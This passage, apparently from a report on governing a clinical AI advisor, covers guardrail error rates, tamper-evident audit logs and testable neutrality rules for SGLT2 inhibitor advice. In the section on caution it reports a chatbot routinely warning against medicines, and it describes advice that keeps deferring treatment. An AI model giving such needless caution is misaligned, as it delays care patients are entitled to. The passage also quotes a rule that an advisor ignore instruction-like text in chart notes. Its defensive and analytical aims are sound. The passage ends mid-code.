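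In Zheng and colleagues' main example, a patient has colorectal cancer with a KRAS mutation, which rules out the drug cetuximab. If a draft plan includes cetuximab, the constraint makes the software log a warning instead of recommending the drug. For kidney function, they insist that the rule refer to the most recent laboratory result, not a fixed value. This design would prevent the March eGFR from going unnoticed, but nobody has built it. They present it as a research agenda and acknowledge that many guidelines are too ambiguous to turn into rigid rules.

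### Missed harm and false blocks

An operator needs two figures to judge any guardrail:

- missed-harm rate = harmful answers released / all harmful answers
- false-block rate = acceptable answers stopped / all acceptable answers

"Stopped" includes answers that the guardrail escalates, because the doctor has to wait for those too.

A worked example needs a realistic share of harmful answers. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of the system's responses. They considered about a third of these a major safety concern. Suppose an advisor produces 1,000 answers, of which 78 are harmful, and its guardrail has a missed-harm rate of 10 percent and a false-block rate of 5 percent:

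| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 70 | 46 | 116 |
| Released | 8 | 876 | 884 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The guardrail reduces the proportion of answers shown to doctors that are harmful from 7.8 percent to 0.9 percent (8 of 884). But 46 of the 116 answers it stopped, or 40 percent, were acceptable. If the advisor improved so that only 10 in 1,000 answers were harmful, the same guardrail would stop 9 harmful answers and about 50 acceptable ones. Roughly 85 percent of the answers it stopped would then be acceptable, even though neither of its error rates had changed.

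Doctors who see mostly mistaken warnings learn to dismiss them. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode about 90 percent of drug-interaction alerts that took no account of the patient, and an intensive care trial in which tailoring the alerts to patients reduced the use of dangerous drug combinations. A guardrail therefore needs retuning as the advisor improves.

A hospital also cannot rely on its doctors to catch harmful advice that the guardrail misses. In the African study, clinicians appeared to have followed the harmful advice fully in 25 of 115 cases and partly in another 42.

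The missed-harm rate is the harder of the two to measure. Reviewing only the stopped answers reveals every false block but no missed harm, so clinicians also have to read a random sample of the released answers. If 7.8 percent of the advisor's raw answers are harmful, clinicians would need to read about 1,280 raw answers to find 100 harmful ones. The emergency physician's five harmful answers out of 30 give only the share of released answers that were harmful. Calculating the missed-harm rate also requires the number of harmful answers the guardrail stopped.

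The acceptable balance between false alarms and misses depends on the rule, so each rule needs its own pair of rates. A hospital may tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a single tenfold overdose, but it may not tolerate that many to catch a missing citation on a general remark.

### How caution can change care

Cautious advice can also alter treatment even when no guardrail blocks an answer. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a large preregistered field experiment at a Chinese hospital, randomly giving some patients access to an AI chatbot before an outpatient visit. In the conversation logs, the chatbot routinely cautioned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings.

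Doctors then prescribed less to patients who had access and ordered more tests for them. The effects were larger among doctors who were receptive to patients' input and among those who usually prescribed heavily. Patients with access were also less satisfied and less likely to follow their doctor's advice.

Chen and colleagues say the chatbot's pattern is consistent with guardrails that developers build into training to limit their liability. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it varied access to the chatbot, not the guardrails. The changes in prescribing and testing also don't show whether patients were better or worse off. Fewer antibiotics may well be an improvement, but extra tests cost money and can lead to needless treatment.

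An advisor with the same tendency might keep telling doctors to repeat the eGFR before starting either heart-failure drug. Each answer would look prudent and pass the kidney rule, but some patients would wait longer for a treatment that reduces deaths. The false-block rate would not reflect this delay. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare treatment with and without the advisor, as Chen and colleagues did.

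## Keeping an audit trail that shows tampering

A guardrail check takes a fraction of a second, and the hospital may change the rule behind it a week later. An investigator who wants to know why the kidney rule allowed dapagliflozin for one patient will start with the provenance record of that answer. The audit trail then shows whether someone had just changed the advisor's settings, who approved the change, and what the doctor did next.

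The order of entries in the audit trail can answer questions that a single record cannot. For example, an advisor that used an eGFR of 38 at 9:14 missed an available result if the laboratory had posted a value of 22 at 9:10, but not if the laboratory posted it at 9:20. The provenance record of the answer would be the same in both cases.

### Logging decisions beside technical events

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what such a trail should contain over a model's whole life. In one invented scenario, an assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. Months after the assistant's launch, a hospital notices that follow-up of abnormal test results is often late. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the hospital needs to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit, and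 how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. In many organizations, that information is spread across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

The table summarizes their framework, with invented examples for the heart-failure advisor.

| Stage | What the trail records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building the base model | Training data and their licenses, test results, decision to release | The supplier releases model version 4.1 |
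| Choosing a base model | Exact version, way of access, restrictions, known risks, responsible owner | The operator selects version 4.1 |
| Adapting and testing | Versions of prompts, search index and guardrails; test results; approval | The pharmacy committee approves version 3 of the kidney rule |
| Deployment | What went live, where, with which settings, and who may change it | The cardiology wards get the advisor first |
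| Use | Questions and answers, guardrail activity, checks for drift, incidents and repairs | A pharmacist reports a wrong recommendation |

Software can log most technical events automatically, but people have to enter their decisions. Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of decision. An approval authorizes something, such as a release. A risk waiver permits a temporary or limited exception to a normal control. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents.

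These decisions belong in the same log as the technical events because a technical entry shows when version 12 of the instructions replaced version 11, but not whether anyone had the authority to make the change. With both kinds of entry in one sequence, simple software can check that every deployment had prior approval and list expired waivers.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source Python library. It attaches to common tools for training and serving models, and a command-line program lets staff record approvals, waivers and attestations in the same file. A checking function reports how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch is. The library shows that developers can add such a log with few changes to their code. The researchers give no timings, have not tried the library in a hospital, and leave the question of how auditors would use it to future work. The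 library also does not keep the log confidential.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it undetected. The library therefore links its entries in a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. The library computes each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint.

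Real systems mostly use a function called SHA-256, which is too laborious to work through by hand. A toy version shows the principle. It turns each record into a number by joining the time and the main figure, so "9:10, eGFR 22" becomes 91022. Then:

fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + record) ÷ 997

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0. For the second entry, 31 × 295 + 91,438 = 100,583, which leaves a remainder of 883. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the 38 in the second entry to 22, to hide the advisor's use of an old value.

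| Entry | Record | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 9:10, laboratory posts eGFR 22 | 91022 | 295 | 295 |
| 2. 9:14, advisor uses eGFR 38 | 91438, changed to 91422 | 883 | 867 |
| 3. 9:17, doctor orders dapagliflozin 10 mg | 91710 | 440 | 941 |

The second entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint. If the forger replaces 883 with 867, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the software computed that entry's fingerprint, 440, from 883. To hide one edit, the forger has to recompute every later fingerprint too. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a similar log for AI-assisted work that a reviewer can check with only the file and a checking program, with no special network. A forger could easily fool the toy function with a different record that also gives 883, but SHA-256 makes finding such a record impractical.

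### What an insider can still do

Someone who controls the whole log can store 867 and 941 in place of the old fingerprints, and the forged chain will pass every check. Deleting the third entry is even easier, since the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that a shortened log looks exactly like one that was always shorter. The checker therefore needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from an independent source. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor has such a source.

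ClinGuard, which checks an AI's proposals before they take effect, has a fuller defense. It writes a human-readable decision record for each proposal. In Wu and colleagues' example of a referral to a nursing facility, the record lists the patient data and evidence that the software consulted, the version of each policy and whether the proposal met it, the two rejected facilities and the reason for each rejection, and the person who must sign.

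A compact ledger entry, called an envelope, then seals the record. It contains separate fingerprints of the patient data, the proposal, the verdict and the resulting action, along with the previous envelope's fingerprint. The software signs the envelope with a secret key, so an auditor can tell which component wrote it. The envelope identifies the exact build of the checking software, but an advisor's operator should add a field for the version of the language model that made the proposal, which the envelope lacks.

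This protection takes little computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a single workstation, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second. Nobody has yet tested the ledger in live care or against a determined insider.

Signatures stop a forger who can edit the log but doesn't have the key, but an administrator with both can still forge entries. Wu and colleagues therefore require storage that accepts each entry only once, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest fingerprint to an outside witness, which is called anchoring. In the toy example, the hospital would send the witness "three entries, ending in 440". A rewritten chain would end in 941, and a shortened one would have two entries and end in 883. The witness would learn nothing about the patient. Anchoring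 cannot protect entries written since the last publication, so a hospital that anchors once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting.

The choice of witness matters because the company running a log may be a party to a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's cloud service, which protects customers' logs with fingerprints but requires customers to trust Amazon. If a hospital blames the advisor's operator for an injury, a log that only the operator holds will not settle the dispute.

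Alu and Oluwadare would instead put the fingerprints on a distributed ledger, a log that several approved institutions maintain jointly. Wu and colleagues argue that within one hospital this adds cost but no extra protection, and that it makes sense only when the parties have no common administrator. A hospital and an outside operator are in that position, but they could get much of the benefit by sending each other their latest fingerprint every hour.

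None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If faulty software writes "eGFR 38" for a patient whose result was 22, the chain will preserve the error. An event that was never logged also leaves no gap in the chain. ClinGuard guards against missing entries by authorizing nothing when it cannot write to the ledger. An advisor could likewise withhold each answer until it has saved the entry, but then it would stop answering whenever the log failed.

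### FHIR's format for audit entries

Hospitals already have a standard format for these entries. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines a record of who did what, when, where and why. An AuditEvent can also cover events that produce no clinical data, such as a login or a change to settings or a policy rule, whereas FHIR's Provenance resource records how a piece of data came about.

HL7 expects every program that takes part in an event to log it. The record system and the advisor should therefore each have an entry for the doctor's question, and a missing or conflicting entry is a warning sign. In release 5 of FHIR, an entry can point to the order, task or care plan it was based on, which helps an investigator see whether anyone acted on a recommendation. This works only if the advisor's answer already exists in one of those forms, for example as a draft prescription.

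Servers normally block changes to an AuditEvent and its deletion, but an administrator may be able to bypass the server. The format also has no field for the previous entry's hash, so the operator has to add the hash chain separately. HL7's *Resource Profile* (2026), an early development version in a draft European guide to AI transparency, adapts the format to runs of AI systems.

### Patient data and the right to deletion

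Keeping the full text of every question and answer for years would help investigators, but patients have an interest in the hospital keeping less. EU data-protection law gives patients a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as records that another law requires the hospital to keep. A hash chain complicates deletion because removing an entry breaks the chain, just as tampering does.

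The usual solution is to keep patient data outside the chain. In Alu and Oluwadare's design, clinical data stay in secure storage and only fingerprints go on the ledger. *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (2026), which concerns connected medical devices, also keeps names and ages off its permanent log. If the hospital later deletes the stored text, the chain stays intact and still shows that a record existed, but no longer what it contained.

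A fingerprint of a short value can reveal that value. There are only about a hundred plausible eGFR values, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint, store that number with the text, and delete both together.

The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only fingerprints of prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. If someone else has a copy of the text, it can be compared with the fingerprints to prove what the tool sent and received. This is too little for a clinical advisor, because without a saved answer nobody could establish which drug it recommended.

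A hospital can set different retention periods for different parts of the trail. Fingerprints, approvals and software versions reveal little about patients, so the hospital can keep them as long as the system's technical documentation, which EU law requires medical device makers to keep for at least ten years. It should keep the full text for as long as complaints and legal claims are likely to arrive, which is well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum. Ojewale and colleagues want the system to also log who reads the trail. They warn against using the trail for surveillance of staff, which is tempting when it shows how many seconds each doctor spent on an answer.

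### When nobody kept the outputs

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates the risk of liver disease and uses a language model to write a report based on guidelines. During development, three liver specialists rated the reports in a blinded exercise, and software scored the quality of the text. The project did not keep the individual answers, the rated cases or the raters' records, so Tokatlı has since withdrawn both sets of results, and nobody can now tell whether the reports were good.

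More of the evidence on the risk estimates survived. The project had reported scores of 0.92 for predicting one-year survival in liver cancer and 0.98 for detecting cirrhosis, where guessing would score 0.5. Tokatlı reproduced the first score from a saved model and a reconstructed test group, although some patients may have been in both the training and test data. A saved printout confirmed the second, but nobody could recalculate it without the individual predictions. A new analysis that kept training and test patients apart gave 0.81 for cirrhosis. Nobody can tell from the surviving records how much of the drop came from the data, its preparation or the choice of model. HepDecide's design had specified an unalterable log of every prediction request, but the study did not verify that the log worked.

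Keeping the outputs is fairly easy. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with intensive care specialists, and the researchers saved a dated PDF of every exchange, archived each chat and copied the responses into a searchable file with the time and the model's name. An advisor's operator would need software to do this for thousands of answers a day.

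### Why rerunning the model is no substitute

An operator could save storage by keeping only the prompts, provided that regenerating an answer on request reproduced the original. Suzuki (2026) tested this in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* by asking seven commercial models, each through two online services, to judge whether medical device documents met a given requirement. Each of the 14 model-service combinations received the same 70 requests five times on each of two days, with randomness turned off wherever the service allowed it.

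None of the 14 models reproduced all its outputs, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one request, for example from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". The quoted evidence was less stable than the verdicts. On one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and its cited passages on 23. One Gemini model gave the same verdicts all day but changed one or two of them the next day, so a single day's test would have missed these changes.

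Suzuki ran an open model on his own server with a special setting and got identical output all 700 times. Servers normally process several users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences then depend on which requests share a batch. The setting removes that dependence. Without it, when eight requests arrived at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict varied on five. The setting made the run 18 percent slower. Even with it, moving the whole system to a different type of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results.

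An operator that rents its model may be unable to rerun it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, returned to four models a year after testing them for bias in investment decisions. The suppliers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service he had used. The fourth was still offered under the same name, but its bias toward founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Suppliers promised zero to six months' notice before retiring a model, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised. He wants the exact model version recorded with every response.

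Suzuki considers stored outputs weaker evidence than exact regeneration, because they cannot show that the approved system still behaves the same way. That matters when a maker has to control changes to a product, but the main question in a patient's complaint is what the doctor saw, which only the stored answer can establish. An operator that also wants to rerun the saved prompt to see how often the model gives that answer should do so soon after an incident, before the supplier changes or retires the model.

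### Reconstructing one incident

The invented log below combines entries from the advisor, the laboratory and the record system to show what might have led to the pharmacist's objection in version B.

| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 24, 10:05 | Setting changed: advisor updates its copy of laboratory results once an hour, not at every question | Operator's engineer |
| Nov 24, 10:20 | Risk waiver: no test for outdated results until December 1 | Operator's product manager |
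| Dec 3, 9:00 | Advisor updates its copy; newest eGFR is 38, from March | Advisor |
| Dec 3, 9:10 | eGFR of 22 posted, from a sample taken on December 2 | Laboratory system |
| Dec 3, 9:14 | Doctor asks which SGLT2 inhibitor to start; advisor uses 38 and recommends dapagliflozin | Advisor |
| Dec 3, 9:14 | Kidney rule, version 3: tested 38, passed | Guardrail |
| Dec 3, 9:15 | Doctor opens the answer | Advisor |
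| Dec 3, 9:17 | Doctor orders dapagliflozin 10 mg | Record system |
| Dec 3, 9:40 | Incident opened: current eGFR is 22 | Pharmacist |
| Dec 3, 9:52 | Doctor cancels the order and prescribes empagliflozin | Record system |

The investigator first checks the chain against the fingerprint that an outside witness received that night, then works backward from the order. The guardrail correctly applied its rule to the number it received. The advisor's number came from a copy that was 14 minutes out of date. Before the engineer's change on November 24, the advisor would have fetched the 22. The engineer made that change 15 minutes before anyone signed the waiver, and the log contains no test after the waiver expired on December 1.

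The same log helps the hospital find other patients at risk. Staff can search for every recommendation since November 24 where the laboratory had posted a new result between the advisor's last update and the doctor's question.

The outdated copy may not be the only fault. Ojewale and colleagues stress that a trail shows the sequence of events but not what caused them. To test the model itself, the investigator can put 22 into the saved prompt and submit it many times. If some answers still recommend dapagliflozin, more frequent updates won't be enough. The advisor's log also doesn't show what the doctor did between 9:15 and 9:17, but the record system's access log might. An entry for the laboratory page at 9:16 would suggest that the doctor had the 22 on screen and ordered the drug anyway.

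## Specifying what the advisor must be neutral about

An audit trail can show how one patient got the wrong drug, but it helps little in version A, where either drug would be suitable and the advisor lists dapagliflozin first in 95 of 100 cases. Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator promised. "Our advisor is neutral" is too vague for any test result to contradict. To make a testable promise, the operator has to specify which factor should make no difference, which answers to compare and how large a shift would break the promise.

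### Six kinds of neutrality

| Neutral towards | What a tester changes | What may still change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Whether the prompt contains text a drug maker paid for | A formulary the hospital has declared |
| Products with the same active ingredient | "Farxiga" or a generic copy of dapagliflozin | Price or supply |
| Clinically irrelevant patient characteristics | A name or pronoun in the record | Kidney function, even where it varies with age or sex |
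| Wording and option order | Which drug the question mentions first | A rewording that adds a clinical fact |
| The user's stated opinion | "I'd go with dapagliflozin" | New information about the patient |
| Contested values and patient preferences | Which priorities the answer takes for granted | The patient's own priorities |

Farxiga and generic dapagliflozin contain the same drug, so an advisor has almost no clinical reason to prefer either. Dapagliflozin and empagliflozin are different molecules, each with its own trials and label, so a preference between them might rest on evidence. If an operator writes a single rule for "competing products", it will either forbid the advisor from using clinical judgment to choose between different drugs or allow it to favor a brand over its generic.

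A rule that option order must not affect treatment is easy to write because nobody argues otherwise, but it is not easy to meet. Ye and colleagues list formatting changes, option order and early hints among the things that change a model's answers without changing the question's meaning. They also describe assistants that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. A rule about opinions has to distinguish them from facts. "I'd go with dapagliflozin" adds no information about the patient, but "the patient's insurer covers only dapagliflozin" is a fact the advisor should use.

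Neutrality about patient characteristics needs more justification, because people disagree about which ones are irrelevant. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) avoids most of the dispute by changing only the patient's pronouns and keeping the clinical facts fixed. An advisor could pass that test and still change its advice based on a patient's name or type of insurance. Broader tests run into disagreement among experts. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians and health equity experts compared a medical model's answers to paired questions, and the equity experts were more likely to say that the ideal answers differed. Before testing, a team should therefore list which characteristics its reviewers consider irrelevant and which they dispute. For example, SGLT2 inhibitors cause genital yeast infections more often in women, so a patient's sex may be relevant to whether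 to start one, but hardly to which one to choose.

### The basic form

Every row of the table except the last fits one formula:

P(R = r | C = c, do(F = f)) = P(R = r | C = c, do(F = f′))

R is the recommendation, C is the clinical facts and any other permitted influences, and F is the named factor, which the tester sets to f and then to f′. The equation has to hold for every recommendation r. It uses probabilities because answers vary from run to run. The "do" means the tester sets the factor and leaves everything else alone.

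The notation comes from causal statistics. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar equation to define when a prediction does not discriminate through a proxy, such as a name, for a protected characteristic. The paper works with proxies because an experiment can change the name on a record but not a person's race. Holding C fixed adapts the definition to advice about a particular patient.

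Kilbertus and colleagues use admissions at Berkeley to show why observation alone is not enough. Women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher. An advisor's logs could mislead in the same way. If the hospitals using a sponsored version happened to treat patients with healthier kidneys, dapagliflozin would come up more often there with or without the sponsor. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can settle such cases in general. An operator can test for sponsor influence more easily than a university can test for discrimination, because it can submit the same case twice, with and without the sponsor.

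"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" calls department choice in university admissions a "resolving variable", meaning one that the protected characteristic affects in a way people accept as fair. This is the formal counterpart of a permitted influence. eGFR is one example, because its calculation uses age and sex. Under the standard 2021 equation, a blood creatinine of 2.6 mg/dL gives a 68-year-old man an eGFR of about 26 and a woman of the same age about 19. Under the US label, the man can start dapagliflozin, but starting it is not recommended for the woman. A specification can allow that difference while forbidding different advice for a man and a woman with the same eGFR.

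The specification's writer must also choose a default. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptical view, in which every route from the factor to the decision is suspect unless someone has justified it, and a benevolent view, which allows every route except those through a named proxy. The skeptical default suits sponsorship better, since an operator can't list in advance every way that money might influence an answer.

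The formula applies to each case separately, because an average across cases can hide a breach. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) likewise points out that fairness measures for whole groups permit arbitrary unfairness to individuals. Suppose a sponsor's text makes the advisor 10 percentage points more likely to recommend dapagliflozin to men and 10 points less likely to recommend it to women. With equal numbers of men and women, the average shift is zero, even though the sponsor has affected everyone's advice.

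An advisor can also satisfy the formula and still give bad advice. For example, an advisor that recommended dapagliflozin to every patient would be neutral towards sponsors but wrong in version B. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) acknowledges this limit in its own definition.

### A specification for the heart-failure patient

No finite number of runs can show that two probabilities are exactly equal. Testers often report that they found no significant difference, which may only mean that they ran too few cases. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to use fewer computing resources, performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

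Singh's remedy works for sponsorship too. The tester declares a margin m, runs the cases in pairs, and accepts equivalence only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within ±m. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √d ÷ m)²

where d is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. With that many pairs, an advisor with no sponsor effect has an 80 percent chance of passing, and one whose true effect is as large as the margin has at most a 5 percent chance. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which lowers the first figure to about 60 percent.

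An advisor that lists each of two drugs first half the time will change its first choice in half of all pairs, even without a sponsor. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula then requires about 10,700 pairs. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples that to about 43,000. If the margin stays at 2 points but there is a true shift of 1 point, the requirement rises to about 31,000, because the true value is then only 1 point from the nearer limit. These numbers would be large for a clinical trial, but they are manageable for software that can submit cases overnight.

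The operator has to fix the margin before seeing any results, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the result they want. When Facchini retested GPT-4.1 after a year, he compared nine measures of bias with their earlier values. Five passed as unchanged under a wide margin and none did under a margin half as wide, though he had too little data for some of the stricter tests.

For a hospital, the margin is partly a question of how many patients it is willing to see moved. If 10,000 patients a year start an SGLT2 inhibitor on the advisor's suggestion, a 2-point shift gives the sponsor 200 of them. A complete specification for the running example might look like this, with invented margins:

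| Part | Version A (eGFR 38) | Version B (eGFR 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Paid text from either drug's maker | Paid text from either drug's maker |
| Permitted influences | Kidney function, other illnesses and medicines, patient's preference, declared formulary | The same list, but kidney function should decide |
| Reference distribution | The advisor's answers to the same cases without paid text | The same, and nearly all should put empagliflozin first |
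| Equivalence margin | 2 points in how often dapagliflozin comes first | 1 point |
| Test | 10,800 pairs for each sponsor, spread over many similar patients | 1,800 pairs for each sponsor, if at most 2 percent disagree |
| Remedy | Withhold the release, remove the paid text, retest | The same, plus a review of past answers to such patients |

Version B has the tighter margin because a shift towards dapagliflozin there goes against the label. It still needs fewer pairs because the kidney limit should make the answers almost identical from run to run. Singh found a similar pattern in compressed models: the sample size depended on how often two models disagreed on individual questions, not on how hard the questions were.

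The margin applies in both directions, because sponsorship also changes the advice if it makes the model recommend sponsored drugs less often. The tester should report how many answers changed in each direction and compare those counts with the changes between two runs without paid text. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed models scored only 0.58 points apart, but 9.1 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right.

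The specification also requires the advisor's rankings to differ between its two columns. If the advisor ranks dapagliflozin first as often at an eGFR of 22 as at 38, it fails, even if sponsorship has no effect on its rankings.

### The objection that no baseline is neutral

The advisor that lists dapagliflozin first in 95 of 100 cases could pass the version A test. If it lists the drug first that often with or without paid text, the sponsor has no effect. The preference may still come from the training data, but an auditor can't call it excessive without some idea of how often the drug should be listed first. Several plausible reference distributions give different rates. The market share and the other conditions below are invented.

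| Reference distribution | Expected share for dapagliflozin | Verdict on 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 percent | 45 points too high |
| Market shares | 55 percent | 40 points too high |
| Lowest cost, if dapagliflozin is cheaper | 100 percent | 5 points too low |
| Formulary that prefers empagliflozin | 0 percent | 95 points too high |

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, use equal shares to measure brand bias in shopping advice. They show a model ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, and take 10 percent of recommendations as each product's fair share. Their index divides a brand's actual share by that figure, so 1 means no preference and 10 means the model always recommends that brand. Equal shares make sense when the products have been made identical. With real drugs, the fair share depends on whether one counts products or active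 ingredients. If a pharmacy stocks Farxiga (dapagliflozin), a generic dapagliflozin and Jardiance (empagliflozin), equal shares per product give dapagliflozin two thirds of the recommendations, while equal shares per active ingredient give it half.

The alternatives have their own problems. Market shares reflect what doctors prescribe, which past advertising has influenced, so an advisor that had absorbed that advertising would look neutral. Lowest cost depends on who pays, since the drug that is cheaper for the hospital may be more expensive for the patient. A formulary has the advantage that a committee is accountable for it, but a manufacturer's discount may have influenced the committee.

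Political philosophers have debated for decades whether neutrality is possible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a midpoint between two positions is itself a position, and that taking no side tends to favor the stronger one. An advisor that declined to choose in version A would in practice leave doctors to their habits, which favors the drug they already prescribe. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his view that neutrality of effect is impossible. An operator may not intend to favor either manufacturer, but its advisor will still affect their sales.

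Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think neutrality is worth pursuing, and borrow Joseph Raz's point that it can be a matter of degree. One of their proposals, "uniform neutrality", comes close to the formula above. They write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means the system gives roughly the same response to a question x whatever information it has about the user. They concede that a system can be uniform and still biased, as the advisor with 95 percent is. In medicine, the definition must also list permitted influences, because much of the information the system has about a patient should change the answer.

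The best reply to the objection is that an auditor needs only a declared baseline, not a value-free one. Suppose the pharmacy committee writes, before any test, "When both drugs are suitable and the formulary has no preference, each should come first in half of cases, because we have no reason to favor either maker." A critic who prefers the lowest-cost drug can dispute that reason. But both sides can agree that a drug listed first in 95 percent of cases is 45 points above the committee's target, and if the hospital publishes the individual answers, the critic can recompute the gap against another baseline.

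The weakness of this reply is that an operator can declare a baseline that suits it. A company whose sponsor leads the market, for example, would have reason to choose market share. Declaring the baseline makes such a choice visible but doesn't make it fair, so the operator shouldn't choose its own. A hospital committee whose members have no ties to either manufacturer should choose it instead, and should also publish results for at least one rival baseline.

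The objection is also weaker against the sponsor constraint than against claims about the right share. The sponsor constraint compares the advisor's behavior with and without the paid text, so nobody has to decide what share dapagliflozin should get. An operator short of time should start with this constraint.

### Choices that depend on the patient

Some decisions have no correct recommendation until the patient says what matters to them. The heart-failure patient may or may not accept an infection risk and one more daily tablet for a better chance of staying out of hospital. For such decisions, the advisor must be neutral in how it presents the options, and medicine already has standards for that.

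A patient decision aid is a booklet, website or similar tool that explains the options and helps people work out what matters to them. Such aids don't advise one option over another, as *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* explains. The collaboration (IPDAS) has set quality standards for them since 2003. Its early standards required balance but, according to *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, offered little explanation of what balance meant or how to assess it.

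*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen et al., 2021) reviewed 64 articles, of which only 13 defined balance, although 42 measured it. Its revised definition calls for complete and evidence-based information on all relevant options, including benefits, harms and what each involves, presented "in a way that does not favor one option over another". It also requires that people can focus on the important points and take them in. The paper recommends experiments to detect bias in new designs, along with the judgments of patients and experts from several perspectives.

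The current standards, IPDAS 5.0, appeared in June 2026. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* that 202 participants from 26 countries agreed on seven criteria that define a decision aid, ten that are essential for reducing bias and 54 that are desirable. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) explain in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that a change needed 66 percent support in each of four groups, including patients and policy makers.

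Several of the criteria translate directly into checks on an advisor's answer:

- It lists every suitable option, including making no change.
- It gives both the benefits and the harms of each option.
- It presents them in a balanced way, with complete citations and a date.
- It states clearly who paid for the tool.
- It gives chances as numbers, with the same denominator and time period for each option (desirable only).

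The last check catches a kind of favoritism that source checks miss. Suppose dapagliflozin and empagliflozin each lower the number of patients admitted to hospital from 20 in 100 to 15 in 100. An answer could say that dapagliflozin "cuts admissions by a quarter" and that empagliflozin "helps 5 patients in 100". Both statements would be accurate and properly cited, but dapagliflozin would sound much better.

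The standards are weaker on funding than the sponsor constraint. They treat disclosing who funded a decision aid as essential, but avoiding funders who stand to gain from the patient's choice as only desirable. An aid about a drug could therefore meet every essential criterion even if the drug's maker paid for it. The standards also rely heavily on people to judge whether a text is balanced, so a hospital would need to ask patients who haven't yet decided, as one of the desirable criteria suggests.

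Unlike a decision aid, an advisor recommends an option. A reasonable specification would have it present the options evenly first, and recommend one only after the doctor has entered what the patient wants. The patient's preference may then influence the recommendation, but the doctor's own guess at the right answer may not. Balance applies only to suitable options. Fisher and colleagues warn that giving opposing views equal space can make weak ones look credible, and an even-handed comparison of the two drugs in version B would have this effect unless it stated the kidney limit first.

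### Writing the rules so that software can read them

A specification in a policy document depends on someone remembering to apply it. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that AI oversight lacks a shared way of writing human intentions that software can check. One of their examples is a specification for a clinical advisor that suggests doses. The advisor must cite an approved pharmacology collection for every dose, and software must check the patient's allergies and current medicines before the advisor suggests one. These rules must hold even if a note in the patient's chart contains text that looks like an instruction. The specification also names the committee that owns it and the two officials who must sign off on changes.

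Their example has no rule on neutrality. One in a similar style could read:

```
spec sglt2_neutrality_v1 {
  applies to: heart failure, reduced ejection fraction,
              no current SGLT2 inhibitor
  outcome: first_listed_drug

  constraint no_sponsor_effect:
    vary paid_text: none, dapagliflozin_maker, empagliflozin_maker
    hold fixed: patient_data, passages, formulary, other_instructions
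    allowed shift: 2 points if eGFR >= 25, 1 point if eGFR < 25

  constraint kidney_limit:
    if eGFR < 25 and no reason from doctor:
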